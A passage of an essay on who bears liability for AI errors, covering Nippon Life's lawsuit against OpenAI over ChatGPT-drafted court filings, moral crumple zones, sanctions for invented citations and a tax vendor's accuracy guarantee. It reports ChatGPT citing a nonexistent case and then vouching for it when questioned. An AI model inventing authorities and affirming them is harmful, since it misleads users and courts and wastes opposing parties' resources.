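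From then on, no lawyer reviewed the software's output before it reached the court. The complaint attributes another 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices to ChatGPT. It also lists 44 motions and similar filings from a second lawsuit, as well as 14 requests that the court accept certain facts without proof. One filing cited Carr v. Gateway, a decision that does not exist. When somebody later asked about that case, ChatGPT gave a summary of it, much as it had told Schwartz that a fake case was real.

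If Dela Torre read each document before filing it, this was supervised assistance, even on Nippon's account. But she lacked the training to tell a promising motion from a hopeless one, and she didn't believe her lawyer, who had given her the right answer. Human review offers little protection when the software's output has already convinced the reviewer.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, assisting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. It seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law* (So, 2026). Nippon also points out that OpenAI did not prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice until October 2025, after most of these events.

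OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the suit. According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill. It also argues that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool in doing so, and that users agree not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. In OpenAI's view, she was responsible for the soundness of her arguments, and it was for the judge in her case to assess them. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarises OpenAI's position as a claim that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT.

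Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI and that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's help with legal work while describing it as a mere predictor of words. Both claims can be true, since a book of legal forms also helps people sue without intending anything. But such a book cannot assess a particular lawyer's letter, and Dela Torre's dispute began with ChatGPT's assessment of one.

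Kalish also notes that Nippon relies on an Illinois statute about unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services looks like a better fit. The case was still pending in October 2026, so no court had yet decided whether a supplier can be liable in this way.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) proposes treating ChatGPT as a defective product, so the court would not have to decide whether software can practise law. On this theory, OpenAI could have built a system that refuses to draw legal conclusions about a user's own case, and a disclaimer does not excuse leaving out such a safeguard.

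A chatbot that refused to discuss users' legal cases would prevent some hopeless motions, but also some good ones. People without lawyers brought half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025, according to *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026), and many of them can't afford any other advice. A less drastic safeguard might be a warning, whenever a user mentions a settlement, that settlements usually end the case and that the software may not know the terms.

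So far, courts have held the person who files a document responsible for its contents. Pierga describes a Missouri case in which the court ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 over a frivolous appeal that cited invented case law. In January 2026, the Seventh Circuit only reminded another self-represented litigant to be accurate and honest. The ABA's guidance on checking AI output covers only lawyers, and a fine may recover little from someone who cannot afford to pay it. Nippon says it has had to pay lawyers to answer dozens of pointless filings.

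### Blame for the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after an accident with an automated system, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Her argument is a reason to be wary of always blaming the person who signs.

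One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them little practice, received much of the blame.

The opposing view is that lawyers sign freely. They can take the time to read a brief, and they can refuse to sign it. They earn fees partly because courts and clients can rely on their signatures. If they could pass the blame to a software company, they would have less reason to check the brief.

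That argument is convincing for the lawyers in Mata and Couvrette. LoDuca could have looked up the cases in minutes, and Murphy had five months to read three briefs. Neither needed to understand how a language model works to discover that a case did not exist. Pfefferkorn points to the heavy workloads of lawyers in small firms, which explain a good deal, but lawyers who have no time to look up a citation also have a reason to take on fewer cases.

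Elish's argument is stronger when someone else sets the pace. Suppose a tax firm's partner gives an employee forty returns to approve in half an hour, or 45 seconds each, and the employee may lose their job for refusing. Punishing the employee after an error would leave the partner free to set the same quota for the next person. A programmer who approves a command without being able to see which files it will affect is in a similar position, except that the interface's designer made the check difficult. Both people have the authority to refuse but lack the time or information to judge when they should.

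In Farris, a Sixth Circuit case from April 2026, counsel had used CoCounsel, a research product that Westlaw's owner sells to lawyers. The court held that the risk of errors remains even when a tool comes from a trusted legal technology provider. Counsel could have checked the citations, so it was reasonable to hold them responsible. But a fine mainly affects the lawyer who pays it and those who hear about it, while a provider that fixes its product prevents the same error for every customer. Making the provider bear some of the loss would encourage that fix without excusing the lawyer.

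### Guarantees from the supplier

Some tax vendors have begun to voluntarily accept part of the loss from errors. Accounting Today's *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* describes Magnetic's agent, which prepares individual tax returns for accounting firms. If an error changes the final tax by $10 or more, Magnetic does not charge for the return. The company set the threshold low so that firms would report even small mistakes, which it uses to improve the product.

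Even with the guarantee, an enrolled agent or certified public accountant at Magnetic checks every return, using the software's notes and confidence scores to decide where to look first. The accounting firm then spends 20 to 30 minutes on its own high-level review. Much of the checking has moved from the firm to Magnetic, which sees the same kinds of error across many clients and should get better at finding them.

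Much less of the liability has moved. If a return costs $150 and an error in it leads to $2,000 in penalties and interest, waiving the fee costs Magnetic $150 and leaves the accounting firm or its client with the $2,000. The accountant also remains responsible to the IRS. Waiving the fee therefore transfers far less responsibility than Hydari and Muzaffar have in mind.

Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, goes further for a narrower kind of mistake. It has long promised to pay penalties and interest caused by the program's calculation errors. Such errors are rare and easy to trace to the software. An agent's mistakes in reading documents or choosing deductions are more common, and the supplier can often argue that the client left something out. Utah's permit for AI prescriptions goes further still by barring Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm, but the state imposed that condition.

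In the spring 2026 tax season, 3 percent of Magnetic's users claimed the guarantee. This figure doesn't measure the share of returns with errors, because one user may submit a single return and another 500, and errors that go unnoticed don't lead to claims. Magnetic also cites 99.9 percent accuracy on individual fields. If a return has 100 fields and errors fall at random, nearly one return in ten would contain at least one wrong field, though many of those errors would change the tax by less than $10.

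Magnetic knows how many returns it has prepared, but the court record contains no equivalent total. If Magnetic published the number of claims per 1,000 returns and had outside accountants recheck a random sample, buyers could estimate how many errors get past both Magnetic's reviewers and their own.
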